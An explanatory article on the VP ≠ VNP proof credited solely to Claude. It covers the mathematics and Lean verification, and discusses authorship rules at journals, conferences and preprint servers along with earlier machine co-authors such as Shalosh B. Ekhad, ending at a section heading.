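# Claude as sole author of the VP ≠ VNP paper

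## The VP ≠ VNP paper and its byline

*VP ≠ VNP over every field* is a 70-page mathematics paper that the American AI company Anthropic made public on 23 November 2026. It proves the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that certain formulas cannot be calculated quickly using only addition and multiplication. An unreleased model from Anthropic's Claude family found the proof. The byline reads "Claude · Anthropic" and includes no person's name.

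Researchers use bylines to credit whoever produced a result and to show who is accountable for the paper's correctness, sources and corrections. When the authors are human, the same people have both roles, so readers rarely need to think about them separately. They do when an AI model is the only author, because someone may think the model deserves credit and still want to know whom to contact about a mistake.

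Anthropic posted the paper in its formal-math repository on GitHub. The company merged the files at 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November (21:43 UTC on the 23rd), according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic also posted a computer-checkable version of the proof, which Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, puts at roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI posted its own proof of the conjecture a few hours later, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

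### The determinant, the permanent and Valiant's conjecture

Valiant's conjecture concerns two nearly identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. If the four numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2 and the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) defines the permanent of a larger table as the sum of all products formed by taking one number from each row without using any column twice. A 3×3 table has six such products. The permanent adds all six, and the determinant subtracts three of them.

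Those minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn entries into zeros until only a triangle of numbers remains, then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. The same operation changes the permanent, and nobody has found a comparable trick for it. For a 30×30 table, the number of products to add has 33 digits. According to Naru News, computing the determinant of such a table takes about 810,000 operations, while computing the permanent with Ryser's well-known formula takes about 970 billion.

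There may be a better method for computing the permanent that everyone has missed. To make that question precise, Valiant limited the allowed operations to addition and multiplication. An arithmetic circuit is a computation that starts from variables and constants, uses only these two operations, and can reuse any intermediate result. Its size is the number of operations. The permanent of a 2×2 matrix, ad + bc, takes a circuit of size three. Reuse can greatly reduce the size. For example, starting with x and squaring three times gives x⁸ in three multiplications instead of seven.

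A formula with an enormous number of terms can still have a small circuit. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(xₙ + yₙ) has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, but a circuit can compute it in 2n − 1 operations. So the length of the permanent's formula doesn't prove that the permanent is hard to compute. To prove that, a mathematician has to rule out every small circuit, including those nobody has thought of, which is why the conjecture stood for 47 years. 新智元 reports that in more than four decades, no one had proved that a general circuit computing the permanent of an m×m table needs more than on the order of m² log m operations.

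VP and VNP are Valiant's names for two classes of polynomials, and the V stands for his name. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, sets out the definitions. Each class contains families of polynomials, with one polynomial for each size n, such as the determinants of n×n tables. A family is in VP if its number of variables, its degree and the size of its circuits all grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP. Berkowitz's method computes it using only addition and multiplication, avoiding the division that the row-subtraction method uses and arithmetic circuits lack.

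VNP consists of exponentially large sums of VP polynomials. In symbols, a family is in VNP if

fₙ(x) = Σ gₙ(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}ᵐ,

where the family g is in VP and m grows no faster than a power of n. The string e works like a row of m switches, each of them 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ᵐ terms.

The 2×2 permanent shows how this works. Give the entries a, b, c and d the switches p, q, r and s, and let g be

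(pa + qb)(rc + sd) × (1 − pq)(1 − rs)(1 − pr)(1 − qs).

The switches have sixteen settings. One of the last four factors is zero whenever a setting selects two entries from the same row or column, and one of the first two is zero whenever it leaves a row empty. Only two settings give nonzero terms, ad and bc, and their sum is the permanent. The same construction works for a table of any size, with a g that a small circuit can compute, so the permanent is in VNP.

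Everything in VP is also in VNP, and Valiant conjectured that VNP contains something more. He showed that the permanent is "complete" for VNP in nearly every number system, meaning that a small circuit for the permanent would yield a small circuit for every other polynomial in the class. In those systems, the conjecture is therefore true exactly when the permanent has no small circuits.

### What the paper proves

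It does not. According to the main theorem, as Faisal reports it, any arithmetic circuit that computes the permanent of an m×m table needs more than

m^(c(log m)^(1/3))

operations, for some positive constant c and all large m. Fortnow writes the same bound with 2 as the base. Since m equals 2^(log m), the two exponents multiply and the expression becomes 2^(c(log m)^(4/3)). A fixed power of m, say m¹⁰, has an exponent that stays put. The exponent here keeps growing with m, and so the bound eventually overtakes every fixed power. That puts the permanent outside VP, and VP ≠ VNP follows.

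The exponent grows very slowly, though. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 and logarithms are to base 2. For a table with 2²⁷ rows, about 134 million, the exponent is only 3, so the bound is m³, or 2⁸¹. The best known method for the same table takes something like 2 to the power of 134 million operations. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the bound as more than polynomial and less than exponential. The number of operations the permanent actually requires could still lie almost anywhere between the bound and what the best known method takes.

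The paper needs a second polynomial to justify the words "over every field" in its title. A field is a number system with the four usual operations, such as the fractions or the remainders after division by a prime number. In some fields 1 + 1 equals 0, so adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent is identical to the determinant, which is easy to compute. The paper covers those fields with the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which takes every round trip that visits each of n points exactly once, multiplies the weights on the trip's links, and adds up the products. Faisal reports that the same lower bound holds for this polynomial over every field, and also applies to circuits that only approximate their target.

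The proof's method surprised people who had followed the problem. Since 2001, a research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory, begun by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni, had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. Fortnow writes that Anthropic's paper uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The paper adapts an older tool of Volker Strassen's to split the problem into two cases. For one, it uses a rank argument, which counts independent rows in a matrix. For the other, it uses what Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", diagonalization, which builds an object that differs somewhere from every item on a list.

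The paper also cites a good deal of the human work it builds on. 新智元 counts more than a hundred references, the earliest being a 1918 paper by Hardy and Ramanujan. Later ones include work by Valiant, Strassen and Mulmuley, and one of the most recent is a manuscript under OpenAI's name.

### Why P versus NP stays open

P versus NP is the most famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most researchers think the two differ. According to Quanta Magazine, many of them also saw VP versus VNP as a necessary first step, because working with a wide range of numbers allows mathematical tools that working with zeros and ones does not.

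Proving VP ≠ VNP doesn't by itself prove P ≠ NP. An arithmetic circuit has to compute the right polynomial, and so give the right value for any numbers. An ordinary program working on bits has to be right only for zeros and ones, so it can use shortcuts that fail for other numbers. For example, x² and x are equal when x is a bit, so a program can replace one with the other, but an arithmetic circuit can't because they are different polynomials. A proof that no small arithmetic circuit computes the permanent therefore doesn't rule out a fast program that computes it by manipulating bits.

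In the opposite direction, researchers do know that if P and NP differ in a version of the problem stated for circuits, then VP and VNP differ as well, though Naru News adds that the argument needs a further conjecture for some number systems. Fortnow points out that the new theorem does not even imply its closest counterpart for zeros and ones, which would be a weaker statement than the circuit version of P ≠ NP. Anthropic makes no larger claim, and the paper's abstract states plainly that P versus NP remains unsolved.

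People can reasonably disagree about how much the result should change their beliefs about P versus NP. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted a related hypothesis earlier in the autumn, and the new proof raised it to 96%.

### What Lean does

The 73,000 lines are in Lean, software that checks each step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions and results already in place. A proof for human readers skips steps the author considers obvious and relies on centuries of earlier publications. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that every step, however trivial, must be written out in Lean, and that only a small part of existing mathematics is available there to build on. This is why the VP ≠ VNP proof runs to about a thousand lines of Lean for each page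 of the paper.

Many ambitious papers fail because of a gap in the reasoning, but that is no longer a serious worry once Lean has accepted a proof. Aaronson says that the Lean proofs certify these results well beyond what mathematicians would normally ask of a journal article. Someone still has to read the theorem and definitions as written in Lean and decide whether they mean what Valiant meant. Suppose the definition of VP mistakenly left multiplication out of its circuits, while the definition of VNP allowed it. VP would then contain only plain sums, the permanent would fall outside it for a trivial reason, and Lean would accept a proof of "VP ≠ VNP" because each step would be valid.

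This is why *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's project for teaching Lean to mathematicians, recommends some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. The post appeared eleven days before Anthropic's paper and is about such code in general. For the VP ≠ VNP paper, Anthropic states in the repository that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matches the paper.

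### Who did what

Faisal summarises the account of the work that Anthropic gives in the repository. The company credits the discovery, the text of the paper and the Lean code to an internal research model of Claude. Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. No human mathematician had checked the proof when it was posted. *Claude再挑戰數學界47年難題宣稱證明 VP≠VNP，但尚待學界驗證* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), gives the same account, attributing both the paper and the code to AI.

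If the account is accurate, so is the byline, at least about where the mathematics came from. The model supplied the idea, the argument and the text, contributions that would make a person the author of a mathematics paper. A human name in the byline would have been odd, since nobody at Anthropic claimed to have found the proof or even to have verified it.

The line about presentation is harder to weigh. Improving the presentation of a 70-page proof could mean fixing the typesetting, or it could mean telling the model that section 4 is unreadable and has to come before section 3, which is closer to what a thesis supervisor does. Either way, some people at Anthropic read at least parts of the paper closely enough to suggest changes before it went public, though the company says that no human mathematician had checked the argument.

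All of this is also Anthropic's description of its own model's work. The company sells access to Claude, and a theorem that Claude found with no mathematical help is better advertising than one it found with plenty. That isn't evidence that the description is wrong, but readers are taking the division of labour on trust, because Lean can check the proof but not who thought of it.

### What the byline leaves out

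"Claude · Anthropic" follows the usual pattern of an author's name and then an institution. Faisal reads it that way and describes the paper as credited solely to Claude, and 新智元 stresses that the author line names no person. But Anthropic has released many models called "Claude", which differ widely in what they can do, and the byline gives no version. The phrase "internal research model" narrows this down only a little, to systems that readers can't use themselves. A mathematician who wanted to see whether the same model would find the proof again would not know which model to ask for and could not get access to it anyway.

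The byline also leaves out the prompts people gave the model, which bear directly on authorship. Someone who only typed "prove that VP ≠ VNP" would have contributed the choice of problem, while someone who suggested Strassen's tool and steered the model away from three dead ends would have contributed mathematics, and might expect to be a co-author if the paper were between humans. The stated division of labour implies something closer to the first case, but only the prompts could confirm that.

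The byline also doesn't show how much effort the proof took. It would be the same whether the proof came from one afternoon's run or from thousands of parallel attempts over several months. 新智元 observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disclosed how long its system had run. Anthropic was more open about Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job that people had expected to take years. The company reported that it took 11 days and involved proving 30,300 theorems along the way.

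The byline also omits the people who chose the problem, started the model, decided that the output was finished and approved the posting. Only days earlier, the company had handled an even bigger result differently. On 20 November, 自由時報 reports, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. 新智元 dates the collaboration from 6 October to 16 November. Readers of that proof could put questions to a named mathematician, but the VP ≠ VNP paper came with only a company and a repository, which Anthropic says it does not maintain or accept contributions to.

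The two bylines may differ simply because a mathematician worked closely on one project and not on the other. Neither Faisal nor 新智元 reports any explanation from Anthropic for the choice, and Quanta Magazine's item of 3 December doesn't mention the byline.

Specialists mostly left out the name that Anthropic had put in the byline. Fortnow writes of "Anthropic's proof" and Aaronson of "Anthropic's result", and neither mentions Claude when discussing the theorem. Newspapers and technology sites, by contrast, put Claude in their headlines.

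## Rules on AI authors at journals, conferences and preprint servers

A journal would almost certainly have returned *VP ≠ VNP over every field* because of its byline, before anyone looked at the mathematics. Since early 2023, most large scientific publishers have refused to list AI models as authors, nearly always on the grounds that a model can't take responsibility for what it writes. Those rules didn't apply here because Anthropic posted the paper in a repository it controls.

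The rules are still worth applying to the paper. They come from editors with long experience of authorship disputes among humans, such as those over lab heads who put their names on papers they had barely read. The rules also separate several things that the word "author" usually covers at once.

### What publishers mean by "author"

The best-known definition is in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. ICMJE is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and it treats authorship as giving people credit for a paper and also making them responsible for it. It recommends that every author meet four criteria:

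1. Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting: writing the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approval: agreeing to the final version before publication.
4. Accountability: agreeing to answer for all aspects of the work, and to see that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

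Anyone who meets all four ICMJE criteria should be an author, and anyone who meets fewer should appear in the acknowledgements instead. Raising money for a study or proofreading the manuscript isn't enough alone. ICMJE also expects the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, to remain available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for more information.

These medical criteria don't bind mathematicians, whose conventions are looser. A mathematics paper usually lists its authors alphabetically without explaining who did what, and by working convention an author is someone who contributed an idea to the proof. Claude would easily qualify by that convention alone. The medical criteria are more useful here because they separate doing the work from taking responsibility for it.

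### The four criteria and the Claude paper

Claude meets the contribution criterion if Anthropic's account of the work is accurate. A proof has no data to collect, so the contribution that counts is conceiving the argument, and the company credits the whole argument to Claude. Somebody at Anthropic presumably picked the problem, but authorship doesn't require that, and picking a conjecture that had been famous for decades is a minor contribution.

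Claude also meets the drafting criterion. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), 张 (2026) agrees with the earlier coverage that the model wrote the paper.

The Anthropic researchers who helped with the presentation are a harder case. If they only edited the text, ICMJE would put them in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did. If they reviewed the argument critically, they meet the drafting criterion. To be authors, they would also need to have contributed to the mathematics, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they did.

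It is unclear whether Claude meets the approval criterion. Anthropic made the decision to publish, and neither Faisal nor 张 reports that anyone showed Claude the final version and asked whether it agreed. Anthropic could easily fix this by asking. ICMJE warns authors against disqualifying a colleague who did the work by denying them the chance to draft or approve the paper, so on a generous reading Anthropic ought to have asked already. But it's hard to know how much Claude's answer would matter, because a human author who refuses to approve a paper can normally stop a journal from printing it under their name, while Anthropic could have posted this one whatever Claude replied.

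Claude fails the accountability criterion because it can't promise to be available to answer questions about the paper or correct it. It could probably explain a lemma that a reader couldn't follow, or supply the right citation if one were wrong. But someone has to keep that particular model running, pass the reader's question to it and post the correction. Each of those steps is up to Anthropic, which says that it doesn't maintain the repository. ICMJE says more generally that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

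A strict reading of the four criteria therefore leaves the paper with no author, because Claude can't answer for the work and, by the company's account, nobody at Anthropic did it. A mathematician who now spent six months on the proof, rewrote the unclear parts and publicly vouched for every line would be the person best able to answer for the paper, but would still meet only three of the criteria and so would be listed in the acknowledgements.

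ICMJE avoids this result by treating AI as a tool. Humans are responsible for any submission that AI helped to produce, and they describe how they used it in the methods section or the acknowledgements. On this view, whoever ran the model did the work, just as a biologist who runs a sequencing machine did the sequencing. That is reasonable when AI has tidied the grammar or drawn a graph, but for the VP ≠ VNP paper it would give authorship to someone who found none of the proof, which the contribution criterion is meant to prevent.

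Putting only the company's name in the byline wouldn't meet ICMJE's rules either. ICMJE allows a large group to publish under a group name, but the group must identify the members who can take credit and responsibility, and each of them must meet all four criteria.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one. The rule is probably aimed at researchers who support a medical claim by citing "ChatGPT, 2023". Taken literally, though, it would also stop anyone from citing the VP ≠ VNP paper under the name of its only author. Mathematicians don't follow the medical rules, so they can cite "Claude [2026]". Those who prefer not to can attribute the proof to Anthropic, as Fortnow and Aaronson did.

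### How the bans began

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks a few researchers had named it as a co-author. Balospe's *AI co-authorship precedents (any officially acknowledged?)*, a fact sheet that flags its own quotations as unverified, describes one such case at a journal published by Elsevier. The editor-in-chief said that the listing had slipped through by mistake. Elsevier then issued a correction that moved ChatGPT from the author list to the acknowledgements, even though it credited the chatbot with a substantial contribution to the writing.

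The general bans followed quickly. Nature ruled, in an editorial that Balospe dates to 24 January 2023, that no large language model could be a credited author and that researchers who used one had to document its use. The preprint server arXiv announced a similar policy a week later. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many publishers adopt, issued its position in February, and ICMJE added AI to its recommendations in May.

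These editors were dealing with papers that a human researcher had written, using a chatbot for some of the prose and adding its name to the byline, sometimes half as a joke. The chatbots of the time invented references and made elementary mistakes in algebra, so it was reasonable to want someone to check what they produced. Removing ChatGPT from the byline also always left a human author whom readers could contact. The VP ≠ VNP paper would have no listed author if Claude were removed.

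### What publishers require now

In February 2023, COPE said that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a submitted work. It added that they aren't legal entities, so they can't declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Conflicts of interest matter for this paper because a journal would want a statement of Anthropic's commercial interest in the result. Readers can infer that interest from the affiliation, but a declaration has to come from someone who can take responsibility if it is wrong. The licence is a smaller obstacle, since Anthropic could sign for whatever rights exist in the text.

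Judging by subject, Springer Nature is the publisher most likely to have received the paper, since it publishes both *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one of the leading journals in mathematics, and *computational complexity*, the specialist journal for this field. *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence* records its policy that large language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". The publisher's stated reason is that authorship carries accountability, and no one can effectively hold a language model accountable. Authors must document their use of a language model in the methods section, or in another suitable place if the paper has no such section, as is usual in mathematics.

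The word "currently" in Springer's policy seems to leave room for change, but a better model probably wouldn't bring it about, because Springer's objection is that models can't be held accountable, not that they make mistakes. Claude's success with Valiant's conjecture makes it no easier to hold to account than ChatGPT was in 2022, so the change would have to come from the law or from publishers' own procedures. Elsevier, which publishes *Advances in Mathematics*, leaves less room for change. Its rule since 2023 has been that authorship involves responsibilities and tasks that only humans can take on.

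Publishers differ more over what happens after authors disclose their use of AI. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, which covers the mathematics published in *Proceedings A*, requires a published statement of which elements of a work AI generated. Editors and reviewers then judge whether the use was appropriate. An accurate statement for the VP ≠ VNP paper would have to list nearly everything in it, and the editors would have to decide whether it is appropriate to use AI to produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture.

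In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in publishing, the most recent revision by a major rule-making body. The committee now describes the use of language models as ubiquitous and their value to science as promising, in sharp contrast to the alarm of 2023. It also extended the duty of disclosure to editors and reviewers, who should report which tool they used and for what purpose, and told them not to enter manuscripts into AI systems that might not keep them confidential. The committee did not change its ban on AI authors.

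The same section has a rule on sources that would be awkward for Anthropic. ICMJE warns that AI tools may use other people's work without attribution, so it makes humans responsible for citing the right sources and ruling out plagiarism. A specialist who knows the literature would have to judge whether the VP ≠ VNP paper credits everyone it should. Lean can't check this, because using someone else's lemma without credit doesn't make a proof invalid.

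Some journal rules only make sense if authors are people. The *Journal of the ACM* receives so many wrong proofs about P versus NP that, except by invitation, no author may submit more than one paper in any 24 months claiming to settle a long-standing problem in complexity theory. This works because a person has one name and limited time. If "Claude" were an author, it would be unclear whether one rejected proof would use up the allowance for every Claude model and everyone who uses one, or whether each new version would get its own.

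### ACM and the STOC conference

Computer scientists often publish first at conferences, and the obvious choice for a lower bound like this one would be STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing. STOC's 2026 *Call for Papers* listed computational complexity among its typical topics. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) sponsors the conference, so ACM's authorship policy matters as well as STOC's own rules.

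ACM has changed its policy on disclosing AI use. The older version is still on the websites of conferences that copied it. RESPECT, an ACM conference on computing education, has it in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. The older version let authors generate content with AI as long as they fully disclosed it, and advised anyone in doubt to disclose. The sample disclosure statement mentions text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations.

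Asiacrypt's *Policy on use of AI tools by authors*, from a cryptography conference that borrowed ACM's wording, includes a much stricter condition. The work as a whole had to represent the authors' own intellectual contributions and could not be "primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities". An Anthropic researcher who put their own name on the Claude paper and fully disclosed Claude's role would still have broken such a rule, because it excludes papers produced mainly by an AI tool.

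ACM has since rewritten the policy. The new text, which appears in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* for the education conference's 2027 meeting, explicitly stops requiring authors to disclose every use of a language model. ACM says it wants to set clear expectations for responsible use instead, probably because readers learn very little from a full list of uses if nearly every author uses a model for something.

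STOC has gone the other way. According to Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, the conference now requires each submission to state how much AI its authors used. William Gasarch is a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, and he posted the piece on 27 September 2026, about two months before the VP ≠ VNP paper appeared. He imagines four possible answers:

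- AI proofread the paper and tightened the prose (which he thinks needs no disclosure).
- AI shortened the proofs.
- The author asked the questions and AI supplied all the answers, and the author has read the paper and takes responsibility for it.
- AI supplied the questions as well as the answers, and the author has again read the paper and takes responsibility for it.

Even the most extreme of these doesn't describe the Claude paper. Gasarch imagined a paper to which the human contributed no mathematics, but he still assumed that a human had read it. 张 reported that, as of 26 November, no mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof in full.

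The question didn't arise in practice. The submission deadline for STOC 2026 was 4 November 2025, and if the 2027 deadline fell around the same date, Anthropic's paper missed it by about three weeks.

### Gasarch's case against disclosure

As Gasarch understands it, STOC won't count any of the four answers against a paper when deciding whether to accept it. He approves, since authors then have no reason to lie. But he wonders what anyone is supposed to do with the information and, if it has no use, why STOC collects it.

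Gasarch put the question to Google's Gemini model and replied to each reason in its answer. He calls the transparency argument circular, because it says the conference wants to know whether authors used AI in order to know whether they used AI. He thinks accountability adds nothing, because authors are already accountable for everything in their papers. On giving credit where it is due, he replies that a conference that really wanted to do so would allow AI authors. Another of Gemini's reasons was that disclosure helps referees watch for convincing errors and uncredited text, but Gasarch answers that they should check for those in any paper. He says he is sincerely asking how disclosure should change the way a referee reads, if it is meant to.

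Clément Canonne, another theorist, asked in the comments why Gasarch hadn't put the question to the chair or members of the programme committee, since they made the decision and would have answered him. The objection is fair and limits what the post can show, because Gasarch rebutted the reasons that Gemini attributed to STOC, which may not be the committee's.

Fortnow replied by asking Gasarch, his co-blogger, why we have acknowledgments or even citations. His point is presumably that researchers record many things that don't affect whether a paper is accepted. Thanking a colleague for a key suggestion doesn't change a referee's verdict, but most people would think it dishonest to leave the thanks out. This seems a good answer to Gasarch's complaint that the information has no use, but it's a weaker defence of a box on a form. A citation gives readers a source they can look up, which "we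 used AI to find the proof" doesn't do unless the authors also publish the prompts.

A commenter called Eldar guessed that STOC was gathering data for a refereeing policy it hadn't written yet. Eldar thought the policy should depend on what one thinks mathematics is for. Someone who sees it as a sport will want no AI, someone who sees it as human exploration will allow AI but prefer papers that a person has guided and rewritten, and someone who sees it as a tool will be happy for AI to do everything. Eldar also proposed the name "handcrafted mathematics" for work done without AI. The VP ≠ VNP paper is a good test of these views because, according to Anthropic, no human mathematician had any hand in the proof. Someone who sees mathematics as a tool would find nothing missing from the paper, while for someone who sees it as exploration, the exploring won't begin until people work out what the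 proof means.

Gasarch had asked what anyone would do with a disclosure of AI use, and an anonymous commenter was already using it to decide what not to read. The commenter said that many AI-written papers are terrible to read, and asked why anyone should read a paper that its authors didn't take the time to write. To this reader, a note saying that the authors have verified the proofs and take full responsibility, which is roughly what publishers want authors to supply, was mostly a signal to skip the paper.

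ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a better reason for disclosure than the ones Gasarch got from Gemini. The organisers think disclosures may help the community understand how AI is changing research, and they encourage authors to give as much detail as they like. In the conference's template, authors list the tasks they used AI for and the tasks they didn't. ICLR treats responsibility separately. If a language model puts a substantial falsehood or plagiarism into a paper, the authors have violated the code of ethics and the conference may reject the paper without review.

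All of this depends on authors telling the truth. Gasarch is confident they will because he believes honesty won't hurt them, but the preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that it often does. Journals tell authors to disclose AI use but seldom tell reviewers how to interpret disclosures, so a reviewer who dislikes AI can mark a paper down for it. Authors who notice this will under-report. The preprint proposes that journals explicitly forbid such penalties, give reviewers guidance on reading disclosures, distinguish between kinds of AI use, and set up a channel for complaints. The anonymous commenter's habit suggests that even this might not be enough, because conferences can't stop readers from closing the file.

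Anthropic had none of these worries. Naming Claude in the byline disclosed its role more completely than any form requires. To comply with the ban on AI authors, the company would have had to replace Claude's name with a person's and explain in a note that the person hadn't found the proof.

### arXiv, ECCC and GitHub

Most mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on a preprint server long before a journal publishes them. The largest is arXiv, which doesn't referee papers but does require submitters to register an account. Newcomers may also need an endorsement from an established author in the field, who vouches for them as genuine researchers. The submitter then grants arXiv a licence to distribute the paper and fills in a form that includes the authors' names. Volunteer moderators check that the paper is on topic and looks like scholarship.

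None of that would have been much trouble for Anthropic, which employs plenty of people who have posted there before, but the author field would have been a problem. In its January 2023 policy, arXiv asks authors to report significant use of generative AI and not to list it as an author. It also reminds them that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they were produced. Somebody at Anthropic would have had to take that responsibility for 70 pages of mathematics that no mathematician had checked. arXiv has a procedure for submitting a paper on someone else's behalf, but it is meant for human authors who have agreed to the posting.

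arXiv has tightened its rules in only one notable way since then. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce in bulk. This wouldn't have affected the paper, which is a research paper with a new theorem.

Complexity theorists also have their own server, the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), which has posted research reports since 1994. Before a report appears, a member of the scientific board checks that it is about complexity theory and meets a basic standard, but doesn't referee the proof. If this paper had gone through ECCC, one expert would have glanced at the argument before it became public, a check that GitHub didn't provide.

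GitHub, a site for sharing software, requires users to have an account and accept its terms of service. These make users responsible for what they upload, chiefly for not posting malware or other people's copyrighted work. GitHub doesn't ask who wrote a file or whether it is correct. It requires no endorsement, has no moderators for mathematics, and doesn't make owners give readers a licence to reuse the material. The owner can replace a file or delete the whole repository, whereas arXiv keeps every version of a paper available, which matters for a result that other people will want to cite, perhaps for decades.

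Anthropic may have chosen GitHub for reasons other than avoiding the rules on authors. The Lean files had to go somewhere that handles code, and keeping the paper with them is convenient. Speed may also have mattered, since a submission to arXiv usually waits a day or so for moderation and the next announcement, and OpenAI's proof arrived within four hours. 张 reports that OpenAI also published through its own GitHub repository, so the companies seem to release such results this way regardless of who is listed as the author.

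张, Faisal and 新智元 all describe the paper as a GitHub release, and none of them mentions a submission to arXiv, ECCC or a journal. The paper's listing on alphaXiv is easy to mistake for an arXiv submission because of the site's name. Brown Institute's *alphaXiv* describes the site as a discussion platform on top of arXiv's papers, where students and researchers can put questions to authors. It isn't part of arXiv's submission process, so a page there doesn't mean that arXiv's moderators have accepted the paper. Readers can discuss the proof there, but Claude, its only author, can't be expected to reply.

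None of the coverage reports that any journal, conference or preprint server has responded to the paper or changed its rules because of it.

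## Other ways of crediting a machine for a proof

Anthropic had several alternatives to the byline "Claude · Anthropic". Mathematicians have been deciding how to credit computers since the 1980s. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians and AI companies used at least four methods, often for models that had done much the same work.

### Shalosh B. Ekhad

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author since the late 1980s. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he owned at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Computers We Trust?* (2013), he has since used the name for whichever computer he is using, from the Dell in his office to a supercomputer in Austria. Zeilberger said he wanted "to make a statement that computers should get credit where credit is due."

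Zeilberger complained to Gallian (2007), in *Joe Gallian's Interview with Doron Zeilberger*, that mathematicians often leave out a computer's crucial contribution or grossly understate it, adding that "human beings are such ingrates." David Bailey, a mathematician at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, similarly told Quanta Magazine that researchers play down the computing in the papers they submit, possibly to avoid friction.

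The bibliographic database dblp lists Ekhad as the sole author of *A very short proof of Dixon's theorem*, a two-page paper in a 1990 journal issue. Claude is therefore not the first machine named as sole author of a mathematics paper, though the work behind the two papers is very different.

Dixon's theorem is the identity

Σ (−1)ᵏ C(2n, n+k)³ = (3n)! / (n!)³, summed over k from −n to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 1, the left side is −1 + 8 − 1 = 6, and so is the right. For n = 2, it is 1 − 64 + 216 − 64 + 1 = 90, which again matches. Mathematicians used to need a new trick for each identity of this kind, and could publish each new proof. Then Zeilberger and Herbert Wilf developed algorithms that find such proofs automatically.

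In the simplest version of their method, the computer divides each term on the left by the right-hand side and calls the result F(n, k). The identity then says that the F's add up to 1 for every n. The computer searches for a second formula, G, for which

F(n+1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k+1) − G(n, k).

When this equation is summed over all k, the G's cancel in pairs and leave zero. The total for n + 1 therefore equals the total for n, and it remains only to check that the total is 1 when n = 0. Finding G can take a lot of algebra, but anyone can verify it afterwards.

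The machine finds G, but Wilf and Zeilberger had the idea that finding G would prove the theorem. Claude's part in *VP ≠ VNP over every field* was much larger, because by Anthropic's account the model also came up with the method.

Zeilberger's joint papers with Ekhad have the same division of labour. *How to Answer Questions of the Type* takes up a puzzle that the mathematician Daniel Litt posted in March 2024. Someone tosses a coin 100 times, Alice scores a point for every HH and Bob for every HT, and the puzzle is to say who is more likely to win. The paper answers this and far more general questions with a program in Maple, a commercial algebra system. Zeilberger writes his own Maple code, so readers who doubt the result can ask the person who programmed the computer.

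Journals were fairly willing to publish papers that credited Ekhad as an author. Its publication list, written as if by the machine, includes papers in the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* and a 1997 paper in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* written with Tewodros Amdeberhan but without Zeilberger. Elsevier now publishes the latter journal, and its 2023 rule that only humans can be authors would exclude Ekhad. The list also mentions a "personal journal" for papers that appear only on Zeilberger's website, which is roughly how Anthropic published Claude's paper.

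It's hard to know how literally to take the byline. Zeilberger warned Gallian that people who know him well don't take him too seriously, and explained his tactics with a rule from the Talmud. If two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half, the first gets three quarters. Anyone who wants half should therefore claim the whole. Naming a computer as an author looks like the same tactic, meant to get computers mentioned in the acknowledgements.

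### Claude as the only author

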